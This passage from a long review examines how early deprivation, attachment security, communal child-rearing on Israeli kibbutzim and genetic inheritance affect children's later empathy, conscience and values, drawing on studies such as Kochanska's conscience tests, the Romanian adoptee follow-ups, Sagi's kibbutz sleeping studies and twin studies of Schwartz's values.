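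Deprivation and threat should affect the brain differently. McLaughlin and Sheridan built on the theory of experience-expectant development to argue that a deprived brain prunes connections it hasn't used, which weakens language, planning and self-control. Threat should change how a child learns fear and reacts emotionally, partly through the amygdala. Researchers can test this by measuring both in the same children and checking whether each has its own effects after controlling for the other. A 2019 review by McLaughlin and colleagues found that threat was more consistently linked to the amygdala and its response to danger, while deprivation was more consistently linked to regions of the frontal and parietal cortex involved in controlling thought.

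Karen Smith and Seth Pollak criticised this approach in 2021. They argued that no known biological mechanism sorts experiences into deprivation and threat, and that the two often occur together. To an infant, being left alone for hours may itself be a threat. They recommended studying features such as how intense and predictable an experience is, when it occurs, whether anyone makes the child feel safe, and how the child interprets it. McLaughlin, Sheridan and others replied that they had proposed deprivation and threat as dimensions, so a child can score high on both, and that these had already proved useful for predicting different outcomes.

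Smith and Pollak's objection is strongest for infants, who depend on adults for both stimulation and safety. The distinction is still useful for comparing institutions. The nurseries Tizard studied, for example, lacked steady caregivers but had little obvious violence, so the children's friendliness towards strangers probably wasn't a response to danger. But the model largely groups conversation, play and affection together, and we don't yet know which of these matters for values. McLaughlin and Sheridan designed the model to explain learning and mental illness, and it doesn't clearly predict whether a neglected child will care about fairness.

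### After allowing for IQ and attention

Low intelligence can't account for the social problems. The adopted children in Tizard's study had above-average IQs and were still over-friendly, and the Romanian adoptees' disinhibition lasted into adulthood even though their IQs had largely caught up.

Inattention is harder to rule out, because in Roy's study the boys with unselective relationships were also inattentive. An inattentive boy might not notice that a stranger finds him intrusive. But the Bucharest trial counts against inattention as a full explanation, because foster care there reduced both kinds of attachment disorder while hardly affecting attention problems.

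The difficulties that remain mostly involve choosing friends, keeping them and judging how to behave with them. Kennedy, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *Social relationships in adults who were adopted following institutional deprivation*, interviewed 16 of the Romanian adoptees at about 25, along with the parents of 18. All the adoptees had spent at least six months in an institution and met the criteria for ADHD at 15, so they were among the most affected. They badly wanted friends but struggled with social norms and often lost the friends they made. Some tried so hard to please people that they neglected their own needs or changed themselves to match other people's interests. Some got on better in casual friendships with older people, much as Tizard's children had got on better with younger ones.

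These adoptees were clearly not indifferent to other people, and their main difficulty seems to be with social skills. But wanting company isn't the same as caring about someone's welfare, and a person may give in to a friend mainly out of fear of rejection. Some disinhibited adoptees also scored higher on callousness, so a minority may have a real loss of concern for others.

A better test would not depend on social skill. Researchers could tell adults who grew up in orphanages exactly what a stranger needs, how to provide it and what they would have to give up, then see whether they help as often as other adults given the same information. If they did, but helped less often than other adults when they had to notice the need themselves, the orphanages had probably damaged their understanding of people more than their concern for others.

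## Attachment and conscience in ordinary families

Almost every baby in an ordinary family becomes attached to someone, but some attachments are more secure than others. Bowlby, who had studied the "affectionless" thieves, spent much of his later career on a theory of why early attachment matters. He published it mainly in the three volumes of *Attachment and Loss* (1969–1980).

Attachment theory suggests how early care may lead to concern for others. A baby whose parent usually comes when it cries learns to expect help. Bowlby called such expectations an "internal working model" of other people and of whether one deserves their care. A child who is reliably comforted also learns to manage its own distress, so another child's crying doesn't overwhelm it. A child who trusts a parent is also more willing to accept that parent's standards. Ainsworth and later psychologists did much of the research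 on this last step.

Fearon, Bakermans-Kranenburg and colleagues, in *The Significance of Insecure Attachment and Disorganization*, list several other reasons why secure children might behave better. One is that they may imitate a kind parent. Another is that parents who are supportive when a child is one are often still supportive when the child is ten. If this continued support explains the better behavior, infancy itself need not have any lasting effect.

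### Expecting help and coping with distress

There is some evidence that one-year-olds have the expectations Bowlby described. In 2007 Susan Johnson, Carol Dweck and Frances Chen showed 21 babies a cartoon in which a large oval climbed a slope and left a small, crying oval behind. Compared with insecure babies, secure babies looked longer when the large oval carried on than when it went back, which suggests they had expected it to return.

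Experiments with adults have tested whether feeling secure makes people kinder. Mario Mikulincer, Phillip Shaver and colleagues (2005) flashed the name of someone the participant relied on for comfort, too briefly for the participant to notice. Participants shown such a name were more willing to take the place of a distressed woman whose task was to touch a tarantula. In experiments from 2003, reminders of security also made people more strongly endorse benevolence and universalism (concern for all people and for nature), two of Schwartz's values. But many findings from experiments with such subtle cues have been hard to repeat, and a moment of feeling safe is very different from a secure childhood.

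*The evolved nest, oxytocin functioning, and prosocial development* describes a study in which children whose mothers responded more to them at 10 months paid more concerned attention to someone else's distress at 18 months and became less upset themselves.

Evidence from older children is weaker. *The Relationship between Empathy and Attachment in Children and Adolescents* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) pooled 59 samples and found a correlation of .26 between secure attachment and empathy. The correlation was .26 for understanding other people's feelings but only .16 for sharing them, although sharing them seems closer to caring. The overall correlation was .28 in published studies and .15 in unpublished ones, so journals may have favoured stronger results. Most participants were teenagers who filled in questionnaires about both attachment and empathy, and a teenager who likes to seem warm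 could score high on both.

### Kochanska's tests of conscience

The psychologist Grazyna Kochanska has studied the third step since the 1990s, mostly in Iowa. She wanted to know whether young children would keep to an adult's standards when they thought nobody was watching, so she and her colleagues filmed them in situations such as these:

- **Forbidden toys.** A mother tells her child not to touch some attractive toys and then leaves the room.
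- **A game that invites cheating.** The child can win prizes by hitting a target, but the rules make this almost impossible, for example by requiring the child to throw facing away from it. The adult then leaves.
- **A mishap.** An adult hands the child an object she says is special to her, which she has rigged to fall apart. Coders look for signs of guilt, such as tension and looking away. The adult later brings back an intact copy and explains that the child did nothing wrong.

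These tests are better evidence of values than a parent's report of good behaviour, because the children have a chance to misbehave without being caught. But leaving a toy alone mainly shows obedience, and a child might do it out of fear. The mishap test comes closer to measuring concern for another person.

Kochanska thought that conscience grows out of what she called a mutually responsive orientation, a relationship in which parent and child cooperate readily and enjoy each other's company. *Assessing the parent–infant relationship* describes how her team measured it in 102 families when the babies were 7 and 15 months old. Coders watched films of everyday activities, such as having a snack, bathing and opening a present, and rated each pair on 17 items covering routines, communication, cooperation and emotional atmosphere. In 2000, Kochanska and Kathleen Murray reported that children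 who had this kind of relationship with their mothers as toddlers and preschoolers showed a stronger conscience at early school age.

One problem is that the measure includes the child's own behaviour. Five of the 17 items are about mutual cooperation, so an easy-going baby raises the score and may later keep to rules because of the same temperament. Rating only the parent avoids some of this problem.

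Kochanska also found that the kind of parenting that helped seemed to depend on the child's temperament. In a 1997 study, fearful toddlers developed more conscience if their mothers disciplined them gently. Gentle discipline made little difference to fearless toddlers, who did better if they had a secure and responsive relationship with their mother. Kochanska proposed that a mild telling-off makes a fearful child just anxious enough to take in the message, whereas a fearless child hardly notices it and needs a positive reason to cooperate. The *Annual Research Review* on early conduct problems describes a similar pattern in her later work. A mutually responsive relationship with the mother predicted fewer conduct problems among young children with high callous-unemotional traits, but not among those with low ones.

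In 2004 she and her colleagues reported that responsive, gentle parenting predicted conscience at four and a half only in children who had been securely attached at 14 months. This fits the idea that security makes a child more willing to learn from a parent. However, each of these studies looked for effects in subgroups of only about 100 children, so the details may not hold in larger samples.

### How different are secure and insecure children?

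Fearon and colleagues pooled 69 samples of children aged up to 12 (5,947 in total) and found that insecurely attached children were 0.31 standard deviations more aggressive and disobedient than securely attached children. *The significance of attachment security for children's social competence with peers* (2014) found that securely attached children got on better with others their age, by 0.39 standard deviations. In *Attachment in the Early Life Course* (2017), Groh, Fearon and colleagues compare these results with a smaller difference in anxiety, depression and withdrawal.

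This table restates the differences in plainer terms, assuming that scores in both groups follow bell curves of the same width. The last column shows how often a randomly chosen secure child would do better than a randomly chosen insecure one, compared with 50% by chance.

| Outcome | Difference (standard deviations) | Overlap between groups | Secure child does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting on with peers | 0.39 | 85% | 61% |
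| Aggression and disobedience | 0.31 | 88% | 59% |
| Anxiety, depression and withdrawal | 0.15 | 94% | 54% |

A nursery teacher who knew only which children were securely attached would do little better than chance at guessing which of two children was more likely to hit someone. The difference in aggression was larger when researchers observed the children (0.58) than when parents or teachers described them, and larger for disorganized children (0.34) than for avoidant ones (0.12).

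These averages may be too high, because the typical study had only about 50 children and small published studies tend to overestimate effects. Nivison and colleagues found weaker links in the larger of their two American cohorts, even before controlling for family background. *Attachment, Mentalizing and Trauma* describes a reanalysis of individual children's data that found no overall difference in behaviour problems between secure and insecure children. Mothers reported more problems in children who were insecure with both parents, but most of this difference came from disorganized children.

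Helping, sharing and comforting are closer to values than peer competence is, but the evidence on them is inconsistent. Martins, Santos and colleagues (2022) reviewed 16 studies in *Attachment and the Development of Prosocial Behavior in Children and Adolescents*. They report in the abstract that nine found a significant link with attachment, but in the discussion they put the number at 11. Only two of the studies observed children's prosocial behaviour directly. Kim and Kochanska found that insecurity mattered most for children who also lacked empathy, and these children were especially unlikely to help.

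Direct observations of mothers predict children's behaviour better than the strange situation does. In the larger cohort, Nivison and colleagues found a correlation of −.34 between mothers' early sensitivity and teachers' later reports of aggression and disobedience, whereas infant security correlated with such problems no more strongly than −.08. But these results were preliminary and did not control for income or education. Sensitivity correlated even more strongly with school achievement (.47), so sensitive mothers probably differ from other mothers in more than how they comfort a baby.

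### From infancy to 30

Attachment often changes in early childhood. *Infant and preschool attachment, continuity and relationship to caregiving sensitivity* reports on 161 Australian children. Of those who were secure as infants, 80% were still secure at preschool age, but 56% of the insecure infants had become secure. Overall, 63% stayed in the same group, compared with about 52% expected by chance.

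Martin Pinquart and colleagues pooled 127 studies in 2013 and found no significant stability in attachment over intervals of more than 15 years. Bowlby expected people to revise their working models as they had new experiences. According to *A Critical Exploration of Child-Parent Attachment as a Contextual Construct*, some later theorists think that an infant "prototype" survives alongside the revised model, much as a chick's first attachment persists after it forms a second.

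The best recent evidence comes from 705 Americans followed from infancy to an average age of 28.6. In *A Prospective Longitudinal Study of the Associations Between Childhood and Adolescent Interpersonal Experiences*, Dugan, Kunkel and colleagues (2025) found that the quality of the early relationship with the mother typically explained about 3% of the differences in how anxious or avoidant participants were in close relationships as adults. Childhood friendships, including how they changed over time, explained 10–11% of the differences in how avoidant participants were with friends and partners.

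In *Childhood interpersonal antecedents of adult romantic relationship adjustment*, Lamb, Dagan and colleagues studied the 505 members of the same cohort who had partners. Both follow-ups concern people's closest relationships, and someone can be a trusting husband without caring what happens to strangers.

Young, Simpson and colleagues (2017), in *Childhood attachment and adult personality*, measured personality traits, which are closer to values. They followed about 170 people born to mothers living in poverty in Minnesota and found that those who had been securely attached as infants were more agreeable and conscientious at 32. Agreeable people tend to be considerate and to value benevolence, so this is some of the best evidence for Bowlby's theory. But it comes from one fairly small sample, and participants described their own personalities.

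### The genetic objection

A kind mother may respond sensitively to her baby and also have a kind child for genetic reasons. Secure attachment would then predict kindness without causing it.

Twin studies make this less likely for infants. Young and colleagues cite studies in which genes explained relatively little of the variation in infant attachment, while the shared home explained much more. Groh and colleagues also found that secure and insecure children differed in negative temperament by only 0.13 standard deviations.

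The results for teenagers are very different. In 2014 Fearon and another team interviewed 551 pairs of 15-year-old twins about their relationships with their parents. Genes accounted for about 40% of the differences in security, and growing up in the same home accounted for almost none. Perhaps teenagers have more influence than babies on how their parents treat them, or perhaps an interview measures something more heritable than how a baby behaves when a parent returns. Either way, a link between security and empathy in teenagers, like the one Xu and colleagues report, may be partly genetic.

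Adopted children are a better test, because they don't share their adoptive parents' genes. In 2002 Geert-Jan Stams and colleagues reported on 146 children whom Dutch families had adopted from abroad before they were six months old. Secure attachment in infancy and the adoptive mother's sensitivity predicted better social development at age seven. Genes passed from parent to child can't explain this, though a child's own genes could affect both its early security and its later behaviour.

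### Trials of parenting programmes

Researchers can't randomly assign babies to secure attachments, but they can test programmes that aim to improve parents' sensitivity or children's attachment. In 2003 Marian Bakermans-Kranenburg and colleagues pooled trials of such programmes. In the randomized trials, the programmes raised parents' sensitivity by an average of about 0.33 standard deviations and children's security by about 0.20.

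These gains are too small to test the theory well. If security correlates with aggression at −.15, raising security by 0.20 standard deviations should reduce aggression by only about 0.03, and a trial would need tens of thousands of families to detect that. When a programme has a larger effect on behaviour, most of that effect probably comes from something else, such as calmer discipline. For example, in 2021 Christine O'Farrelly and colleagues reported a trial with 300 British families whose toddlers had early behaviour problems. Home visitors filmed parents with their children and discussed the films with the parents, and the children's behaviour problems fell by 0.20 standard deviations compared with the control group.

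Few trials have measured empathy or moral conduct. *Parenting interventions to support parent/child attachment and psychosocial adjustment* reviews trials with foster and adoptive families. In four studies, attachment programmes improved children's observed positive behaviour by 0.39 standard deviations, but this category covers behaviour with caregivers, which isn't the same as empathy. In a trial with families known to child protection services, Teresa Lind and colleagues (2020) found that three-year-olds whose parents had received an attachment programme were more compliant than those in the control group. Kochanska studied compliance, among other things, but it is less closely related to values than guilt is.

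The trials that come closest to measuring character taught parents about play, praise and consistent discipline, without focusing on attachment. In 2014 Stephen Scott and colleagues followed up two of them in Britain. One included 120 children aged three to seven whom doctors had referred for severe antisocial behaviour. Years later, those whose parents had taken the course had fewer antisocial character traits, such as manipulativeness and lack of remorse. The other included 109 children with milder problems. Their behaviour improved a lot at first, but no effect on conduct or character remained at the follow-up.

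So changing how parents behave can probably affect something close to conscience in children who already have serious problems. The trials don't show that making an ordinary child more secure changes what the child values.

### The cultural objection

The anthropologist Robert LeVine and the psychologist Heidi Keller have argued that attachment theorists mistake the ideals of middle-class Western parents for the needs of all children. LeVine studied Gusii mothers in Kenya, who responded quickly when their babies cried but seldom chatted or played with them. They wanted calm babies who would become respectful children. Keller and her colleagues studied the Nso of Cameroon. Several people look after each Nso baby, and mothers discourage strong displays of emotion. Many Nso one-year-olds stayed calm when a stranger picked them up. An observer who expected secure babies to protest could easily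 misjudge them as insecure.

LeVine also reinterpreted a study from northern Germany in which about half the babies were avoidant. Their mothers valued self-reliance and encouraged them not to cling. He saw the babies' avoidance as the start of learning a local virtue, not a result of poor care. If he is right, the strange situation partly measures which values babies are taught, and a "secure" rating partly reflects being brought up to show feelings the way Americans do.

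Defenders of the theory reply that sensitivity means noticing what a baby needs and providing it, which a parent can do without speaking, by feeding or carrying the baby. In one small study, most Gusii babies were securely attached to their mothers. Judi Mesman and colleagues (2016) asked mothers from 26 cultural groups to describe the ideal mother, and the descriptions largely matched researchers' idea of a sensitive one. Xu and colleagues found a stronger link between attachment and empathy in Eastern countries (.31) than in Western ones (.21), which counts against the idea that the link exists only in the West. But most of the studies behind these figures used questionnaires, so they don't show that the strange situation works everywhere.

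The reply argues convincingly that babies need someone responsive, but it doesn't show that children need face-to-face play or one main caregiver to become considerate adults. Gusii and Nso parents expect their children to help with younger siblings and household work from an early age, and many Western parents would be pleased if their own children were as responsible.

### How much could security explain?

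Attachment security in infancy correlates with later social behaviour at about .10 to .20, or 1–4% of the variation. The share for adult values is probably near the bottom of that range, because the higher correlations mostly come from studies that did not control for family background, and adults have had many more years to change.

Measurement error could hide a stronger link, since a 20-minute procedure measures a relationship only roughly. When Nivison and colleagues combined three early measures of attachment, the correlation with social competence rose to about .22 before controls, equivalent to 5% of the variation. Security of attachment therefore probably explains 1–2% of the differences in how much ordinary adults care about other people, and is unlikely to explain more than 5%.

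Security could also affect values in a way these correlations would not show. If it makes children more willing to adopt their parents' standards, it should make the children of generous parents more generous, but it may make the children of bigoted parents more bigoted. These effects could cancel out when averaged over many families. To detect them, researchers would need to measure parents' values as well as children's, and check whether secure children grow up to resemble their parents more closely than insecure children do.

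## Collective child-rearing in the Israeli kibbutzim

Nearly all the studies of attachment and conscience in ordinary families followed children raised at home by their parents. In the Israeli kibbutzim, the community took over much of the work of raising children, partly to change what the next generation valued. A kibbutz is a village whose members own property in common and traditionally share all income equally. The first dates from 1909, and by the early 1990s there were about 260.

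The founders were mostly young socialists from Eastern Europe. According to *"Children of the Dream" Revisited* (Aviezer, van IJzendoorn and colleagues, 1994), they wanted to free women from child care, end fathers' absolute authority and restrain individualism. They hoped to raise a new type of person, who would share willingly and not be possessive. They also had practical reasons for keeping the children together. In the early years the children lived in the only brick building and always had enough to eat, while the adults lived in tents on rationed food.

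### How the children lived

Until the 1970s, babies usually went straight from hospital to an infants' house. A trained caregiver, called a metapelet, fed and washed them and later taught them table manners and sharing. Three or four children slept in each bedroom. They spent the late afternoon and evening with their parents, who then took them back to the children's house and put them to bed. According to PRI (2013), an American public radio organisation, even gifts such as a new sweater or a toy truck belonged to the whole group. In many houses, though, each child had a private corner for personal things.

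At night, two women looked after all the children under 12 in the kibbutz. They listened over intercoms, made rounds, and handed over to another pair after a week. Many societies share child care among several adults, but a survey of 183 societies found none in which babies regularly slept away from their parents.

The children's houses were very different from Romanian orphanages. By the later decades there was one adult for every three or four children, and the children saw their parents every day. The main weakness was caregiver turnover, which a 1960s survey found to be 25–33% a year.

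### Nights without a parent

In 1985 Abraham Sagi and colleagues used the strange situation procedure to test 85 babies who slept in children's houses. They also tested 36 babies from city day care with their mothers. Only 59% of the kibbutz babies were securely attached to their mothers, compared with 75% of the city babies. But 67% of the kibbutz babies were securely attached to their fathers, which is about the usual rate, so the procedure wasn't simply making all kibbutz babies look insecure.

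Sagi suspected that the nights were responsible. By then many kibbutzim let children sleep at home, so researchers could compare babies who spent their days in similar ways but slept in different places. Sagi, van IJzendoorn and colleagues (1994), in *Sleeping Out of Home in a Kibbutz Communal Arrangement*, observed 48 babies aged 14 to 22 months, each from a different infants' house. The people who classified the babies' behaviour didn't know where each baby slept.

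| Sleeping arrangement | Babies | Securely attached to mother |
|---|---|---|
| Children's house | 23 | 48% |
| Parents' home | 25 | 80% |

The two groups of babies had similar temperaments and equally good daytime care, and their mothers played with them equally well. Mothers whose babies slept at home went away without them more often, for example on short holidays, so fewer separations of that kind can't explain the home sleepers' greater security.

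Babies in the children's houses cried at night about ten times a week on average, and the woman who came was often someone they barely knew. Sagi and colleagues think that a mother who responds all day but never at night seems inconsistent to a baby. Such care should produce resistant attachment. However, the type of insecurity is not good evidence for this explanation, because under Ainsworth's original three classes every insecure baby was resistant, whether they slept in the children's houses or at home. Insecure babies elsewhere in Israel also tend to be resistant.

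The difference between the groups is better evidence, though the study was small. A simple calculation from the published counts gives a 95% confidence interval of about 6 to 58 percentage points. The researchers couldn't assign kibbutzim to a sleeping arrangement, and communal sleeping had been the policy of the more strictly socialist movement, whose kibbutzim were stricter in other ways too. Sagi and colleagues reply that parents in the two groups were similarly child-oriented. All the communal kibbutzim in the study voted to change their sleeping arrangement within about two years, and many had delayed only because they couldn't afford larger family homes.

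### From kindergarten to adulthood

David Oppenheim, Sagi and Michael Lamb saw most of the 1985 babies again at age five. Children who had been securely attached to their metapelet were more empathic and independent in kindergarten. Secure attachment to either parent predicted none of these outcomes. If early security helps a child to become concerned for others, someone other than the mother can provide it. But kindergarten was much like the infants' house, and an easy-going baby might get on well with the staff in both.

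Kibbutz children also had strong ties to each other. Hildy Ross and colleagues (1992) watched two groups of toddlers who averaged 20 months old. When two fought over something, a third sometimes stepped in to mediate, scold or make up for the loss. The toddlers seemed to take some account of whose toy it was, but the child with more allies usually won.

The psychologist Albert Rabin compared kibbutz children in the 1950s with children from moshavim, semi-communal villages where families live together. The kibbutz babies were somewhat behind in social and verbal development, but they had caught up by age ten. Twenty years later, Rabin and Benjamin Beit-Hallahmi found the two groups very similar in education, achievement, marriage and how much they identified with their parents. Some evidence suggested that the kibbutz group found it harder to form intimate friendships, much like Tizard's teenagers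 from the London nurseries.

Miri Scharf (2001) interviewed 131 Israelis aged 16 to 18. Those who had slept communally throughout childhood gave less secure accounts of their relationships than those from the city or from kibbutzim where children slept at home. Teenagers who had moved home before the age of six did not show this difference. The difference is harder to find in adults. Mothers who had slept in children's houses have described themselves as no less secure than other mothers, though they disapproved of communal sleeping.

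Early observers had expected kibbutz children to turn out worse than they did. The psychoanalyst Bruno Bettelheim, who wrote a well-known 1969 book about them, thought they grew up emotionally flat but became capable adults. Aviezer and colleagues cite a 1971 report that delinquency and drug abuse were rare among them. Living in a small, close community might have kept delinquency low whether the children slept communally or with their parents.

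### Did the children learn to share?

In 1969 Ariella Shapira and Millard Madsen tested how well kibbutz and city children cooperated. Four children sat at the corners of a board, each holding a string tied to a pen in the middle. No child could steer the pen alone, and any child could stop it by pulling the other way. When the whole group won prizes together, both kibbutz and city children cooperated. In later rounds, each child won a prize only when the pen crossed that child's own circle. City children began to pull against each other, and as a result few of them won anything, while kibbutz children mostly took turns.

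Taking turns was also the best way for each child to win, so the kibbutz children may have been better at organising themselves without being more generous. Their upbringing had given them a lot of practice at this. Their parents, caregivers and teachers all encouraged sharing, so it is hard to tell whether group living or being taught to share made the difference.

Two results suggest that the teaching mattered. Charles Richman (1990) found that kindergarten children shared more if their metapelet had been born on a kibbutz, and helped more if their parents and caregivers had been. He concluded that these adults expected more of the children. In another study, kibbutz toddlers who slept at home played together in more mature ways than those who slept communally, so children evidently did not need to spend their nights together to learn to get along.

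Attitudes to money also followed the surrounding community to some extent. *Economic socialization in the kibbutz and the town in Israel* (1990) reports that kibbutz children gave more socialist answers and city children more capitalist ones. The differences were not very large, even though the kibbutz practised socialism every day.

### Cooperation with insiders and outsiders

Adults' behaviour is a better test of whether the founders succeeded. For *Just How Cooperative are Kibbutz Members?* (2002), Ruffle and Sosis visited members of four traditional kibbutzim at home and had them play a game for money with an anonymous partner. Each player decided how much to take from a shared envelope of 100 shekels, then worth about $25. If the two took more than 100 in total, both got nothing. Otherwise the researchers increased whatever was left by half and divided it equally between the players.

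If both players take 50, each ends up with 50. If both take 30, the remaining 40 grows to 60 and each ends up with 60. If neither takes anything, each gets 75. But as long as the total stays within 100, a player who takes an extra shekel gains a quarter of a shekel and costs the other player three quarters.

| Player | Partner | Average taken (shekels) |
|---|---|---|
| Kibbutz member | Member of the same kibbutz | 29.6 |
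| Kibbutz member | City resident | 35.2 |
| City resident | Kibbutz member | 35.6 |

Players whose partner came from elsewhere knew only that the partner lived in another settlement in Israel. Kibbutz members took significantly less when they played with someone from their own community, but treated outsiders just as city residents did. They may have valued fellow members' welfare more than other people's. They may also have expected cooperation in return or wanted to protect the good atmosphere at home, and neither of these motives requires caring about the other player for his own sake.

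Members who had grown up on a kibbutz were, if anything, less cooperative with their own community. Among people of the same age, those who had spent more of their lives on a kibbutz took more. Members born on a kibbutz took about six shekels more than those who had joined later, though the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). In the published version, *Cooperation and the in-group-out-group bias*, Ruffle and Sosis conclude that self-selection, not kibbutz upbringing, largely explains the members' cooperation.

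This counts against the founders' theory, but the comparison is with people who gave up a private income to join a kibbutz, and they are probably unusually committed to sharing. Members born there may stay because their family is there. They could be less cooperative than the people who joined and still be more cooperative than if they had grown up in a city.

Such comparisons are even harder because some members were more likely to leave than others. The economist Ran Abramitzky found that better-educated and more skilled members, who had more to gain from private salaries, left more often. Those who stayed may have believed more strongly in equality, or they may have benefited more from it. To measure the effect of the upbringing, researchers would need to trace everyone raised in the same children's houses, including those who later left the kibbutz.

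Adult life also seems to affect how members treat each other. Many kibbutzim have privatised since the economic crisis of the 1980s, and some now pay members different salaries. In *Ideology, Religion, and the Evolution of Cooperation*, Sosis and Ruffle report that members of collective kibbutzim cooperated more than city residents but members of privatised ones did not. The privatised kibbutzim had raised their children communally too, so a communal childhood was not enough to keep cooperation high. However, less cooperative kibbutzim may have privatised sooner.

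Ruffle and Sosis (2007) found that men on religious kibbutzim cooperated more than religious women or secular members of either sex, and that men who took part in communal ritual more frequently were more cooperative. Religious women grew up in the same communities but took less part in these rituals. Ritual may encourage cooperation, or cooperative men may attend more often.

Attitudes to equality can also change in adulthood. Abramitzky and colleagues compared kibbutzim that introduced unequal pay at different times. After the change, members became more favourable to market wages and private ownership, although they still supported helping weaker members. Their childhoods were already behind them, so at least part of their view of property depended on their circumstances as adults.

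### Sexual interest between people raised together

In 1891 the anthropologist Edvard Westermarck proposed that people who live closely together as small children feel no sexual interest in each other later. This would discourage incest even if people could not recognise their relatives. The proposed effect is roughly the reverse of sexual imprinting in fostered sheep and goats, in which early contact leads to later attraction. Kibbutz children provided a way to test Westermarck's idea, because they grew up like siblings but were mostly unrelated and free to marry.

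The sociologist Joseph Shepher, a kibbutz member, examined the records of 2,769 marriages and published his results in 1971. He found none between two people who had been in the same children's group continuously from birth to age six. He concluded that those years were a sensitive period for a kind of negative imprinting.

People can feel attracted to someone without marrying them, though. A children's group was small, its members were almost the same age, and at 18 most of them left for the army, where they met many other people, so few marriages within a group would be expected even if its members found each other attractive. Eran Shor and Dalit Simchai (2009) interviewed 60 adults who had grown up in children's houses. Very few recalled any aversion to their peers. Many had been attracted to at least one of them, and others had been indifferent. Shor and Simchai suggest that close-knit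 groups discouraged couples because a couple would have threatened the group's unity.

Debra Lieberman and Thalma Lobel (2012) found that the longer adults raised on kibbutzim had lived with a peer as children, the more averse they were to sex with that peer and the more willing they were to make sacrifices for them. Living together in childhood may therefore weaken attraction on average, but the interviews do not fit Shepher's stronger claim that six years together prevents it.

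Lieberman and Lobel also report that people who had lived together longer more strongly disapproved, on moral grounds, of sex between other people raised together. This is one of the few findings that connect a specific childhood experience with a moral judgement. But the length of time participants lived together wasn't randomly assigned, and those who spent more years in a group also had more time to learn its rules.

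### Why the children moved home

Some kibbutzim never adopted communal sleeping, and others had doubts about it by the 1950s. By the early 1990s only three of the 260 still practised it. Mothers led the campaign for change, and most caregivers supported them. *The effect of children's sleeping arrangements (Communal vs. Familial) on fatherhood* describes a survey of 40 kibbutz fathers. Only seven preferred communal sleeping, and all seven were over 50. Fathers whose children slept at home were more involved with them and more satisfied with fatherhood.

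In 1975 Shepher and the anthropologist Lionel Tiger argued that women were returning to an evolved preference for being close to their children. The absence of communal infant sleeping in the survey of 183 societies fits this explanation. So does the fact that many of the parents who ended the practice had grown up with it but did not want it for their own children. In *Balancing the family and the collective in raising children*, Aviezer, Sagi and Van Ijzendoorn even call the end of communal sleeping predestined.

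Economic and cultural changes mattered too. Prosperity in the 1960s and 1970s paid for larger family homes, and younger members were less committed to the ideology. Kibbutz women also had not gained the equality they expected. Men never took jobs as caregivers, and many women frustrated with the work open to them put more effort into motherhood. A woman with a more interesting job might have been less eager to have the children home every night. Fogiel-Bijaoui describes the change in sleeping arrangements as part of a wider transfer of functions from the community to the family.

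A general drift towards private life doesn't fully explain when the children moved home, though. The move was expensive, and many kibbutzim made it in the 1980s despite being in debt. Some also kept equal incomes long after they had given up the children's houses. Parents seem to have minded being apart from their children at night more than they minded sharing their pay, which is what an innate preference for closeness would predict. It doesn't follow that people are innately possessive about property. The founders had treated attachment to one's own children and to one's own belongings as parts of the same problem, but many of their descendants gave up on changing the first while continuing to share their money.

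## Twin and adoption studies: does ordinary parenting shape adult values?

Children tend to resemble their parents in their values. Genes could explain this resemblance, just as they could explain the link between secure attachment and kindness. Twin and adoption studies try to separate genes from upbringing by comparing relatives who share different amounts of each.

### Working out the effect of the home

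Identical twins have almost exactly the same genes, while fraternal twins share, on average, half of the genes that differ between people. Both kinds usually grow up in the same home at the same time, so if identical twins are more alike than fraternal twins, genes are probably the reason.

Researchers divide the differences between people in a population into three parts:

- A is heritability, the share of the differences that goes with genetic differences.
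- C is the shared environment, meaning whatever makes children raised in the same home more alike, apart from their genes.
- E is everything else, such as an illness that only one twin had, chance events in the womb, and errors of measurement.

They can estimate all three from two correlations, rMZ for identical (monozygotic) twins and rDZ for fraternal (dizygotic) twins:

1. Identical twins share all of A and all of C, so rMZ = A + C.
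2. Fraternal twins share half of A and all of C, so rDZ = ½A + C.
3. Subtracting the second equation from the first leaves ½A, so A = 2(rMZ − rDZ).
4. C is the rest of the identical twins' correlation, so C = rMZ − A = 2rDZ − rMZ.
5. Only E makes identical twins differ, so E = 1 − rMZ.

Suppose identical twins' scores on a questionnaire about helping others correlate at .45, and fraternal twins' scores at .25. Genes would then explain 40% of the differences in helpfulness (A = 2(.45 − .25) = .40), the shared home 5% (C = .50 − .45 = .05), and everything else 55% (E = 1 − .45 = .55).

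An effect of 5% is larger than it sounds. If helpfulness is scaled to have a standard deviation of 1, the effect of homes on it has a standard deviation of √.05, or about 0.22. A home whose effect is one standard deviation better than average would move a typical child from the 50th percentile of helpfulness to about the 59th. Studies need many twins to measure C accurately. Even with 1,000 identical and 1,000 fraternal pairs, the 95% confidence interval in this example would run from about −.08 to .18.

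High heritability doesn't mean a trait is innate. In *Heritability* (2025), Byrnes repeats an example from the sociologist Christopher Jencks about a society that despises children with red hair. Their mothers underfeed them, other children bully them, and they grow up with low IQ scores. Genes for red hair would then count as genes for low IQ, even though the harm came from how people treated the children.

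### Values and concern for others

Schermer, Feather and colleagues (2008), in *Phenotypic, Genetic, and Environmental Properties of the Portrait Values Questionnaire*, asked 690 Australian twins aged 18 to 33 how much they resembled people in short descriptions, such as someone who likes to do things in an original way. The answers gave scores for Schwartz's ten values. On average across the ten, genes explained 23% of the differences in scores, the shared home 6% and everything else 71%.

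These figures are rough because the sample included only 280 complete pairs. For universalism, the estimate of C was 2%, but the confidence interval ran from 0 to 34.5%. Each scale had only three to six items, so a good part of E must be measurement error. *Beyond culture and the family* (2020) reviewed all the published twin studies of values and found the same general pattern. The statistically significant heritability estimates ranged from 24.5% to 85.7%, and the shared environment generally mattered less.

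Kandler, Gottschling and Spinath (2016), in *Genetic and Environmental Parent–Child Transmission of Value Orientations*, found a similar pattern when they compared 399 pairs of twins aged 7 to 11 with their mothers and fathers on eight values. The children resembled their parents mainly because they shared genes, and most of the differences between children came from influences that family members didn't share. This is surprising because children of that age still depend on their parents for almost everything.

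Schermer and colleagues cite an older finding that seems to conflict with this. In a 1996 study by Meg Rohan and Mark Zanna, parents and their sons correlated at .44 on average across Schwartz's values. A parent and child share half their genes, so a heritability of 23% would produce a correlation of only about .12. The rest could be parental influence. But if the .44 came from comparing whole rankings of values, some of it would have nothing to do with family, because most people put benevolence above power and even strangers' rankings tend to match.

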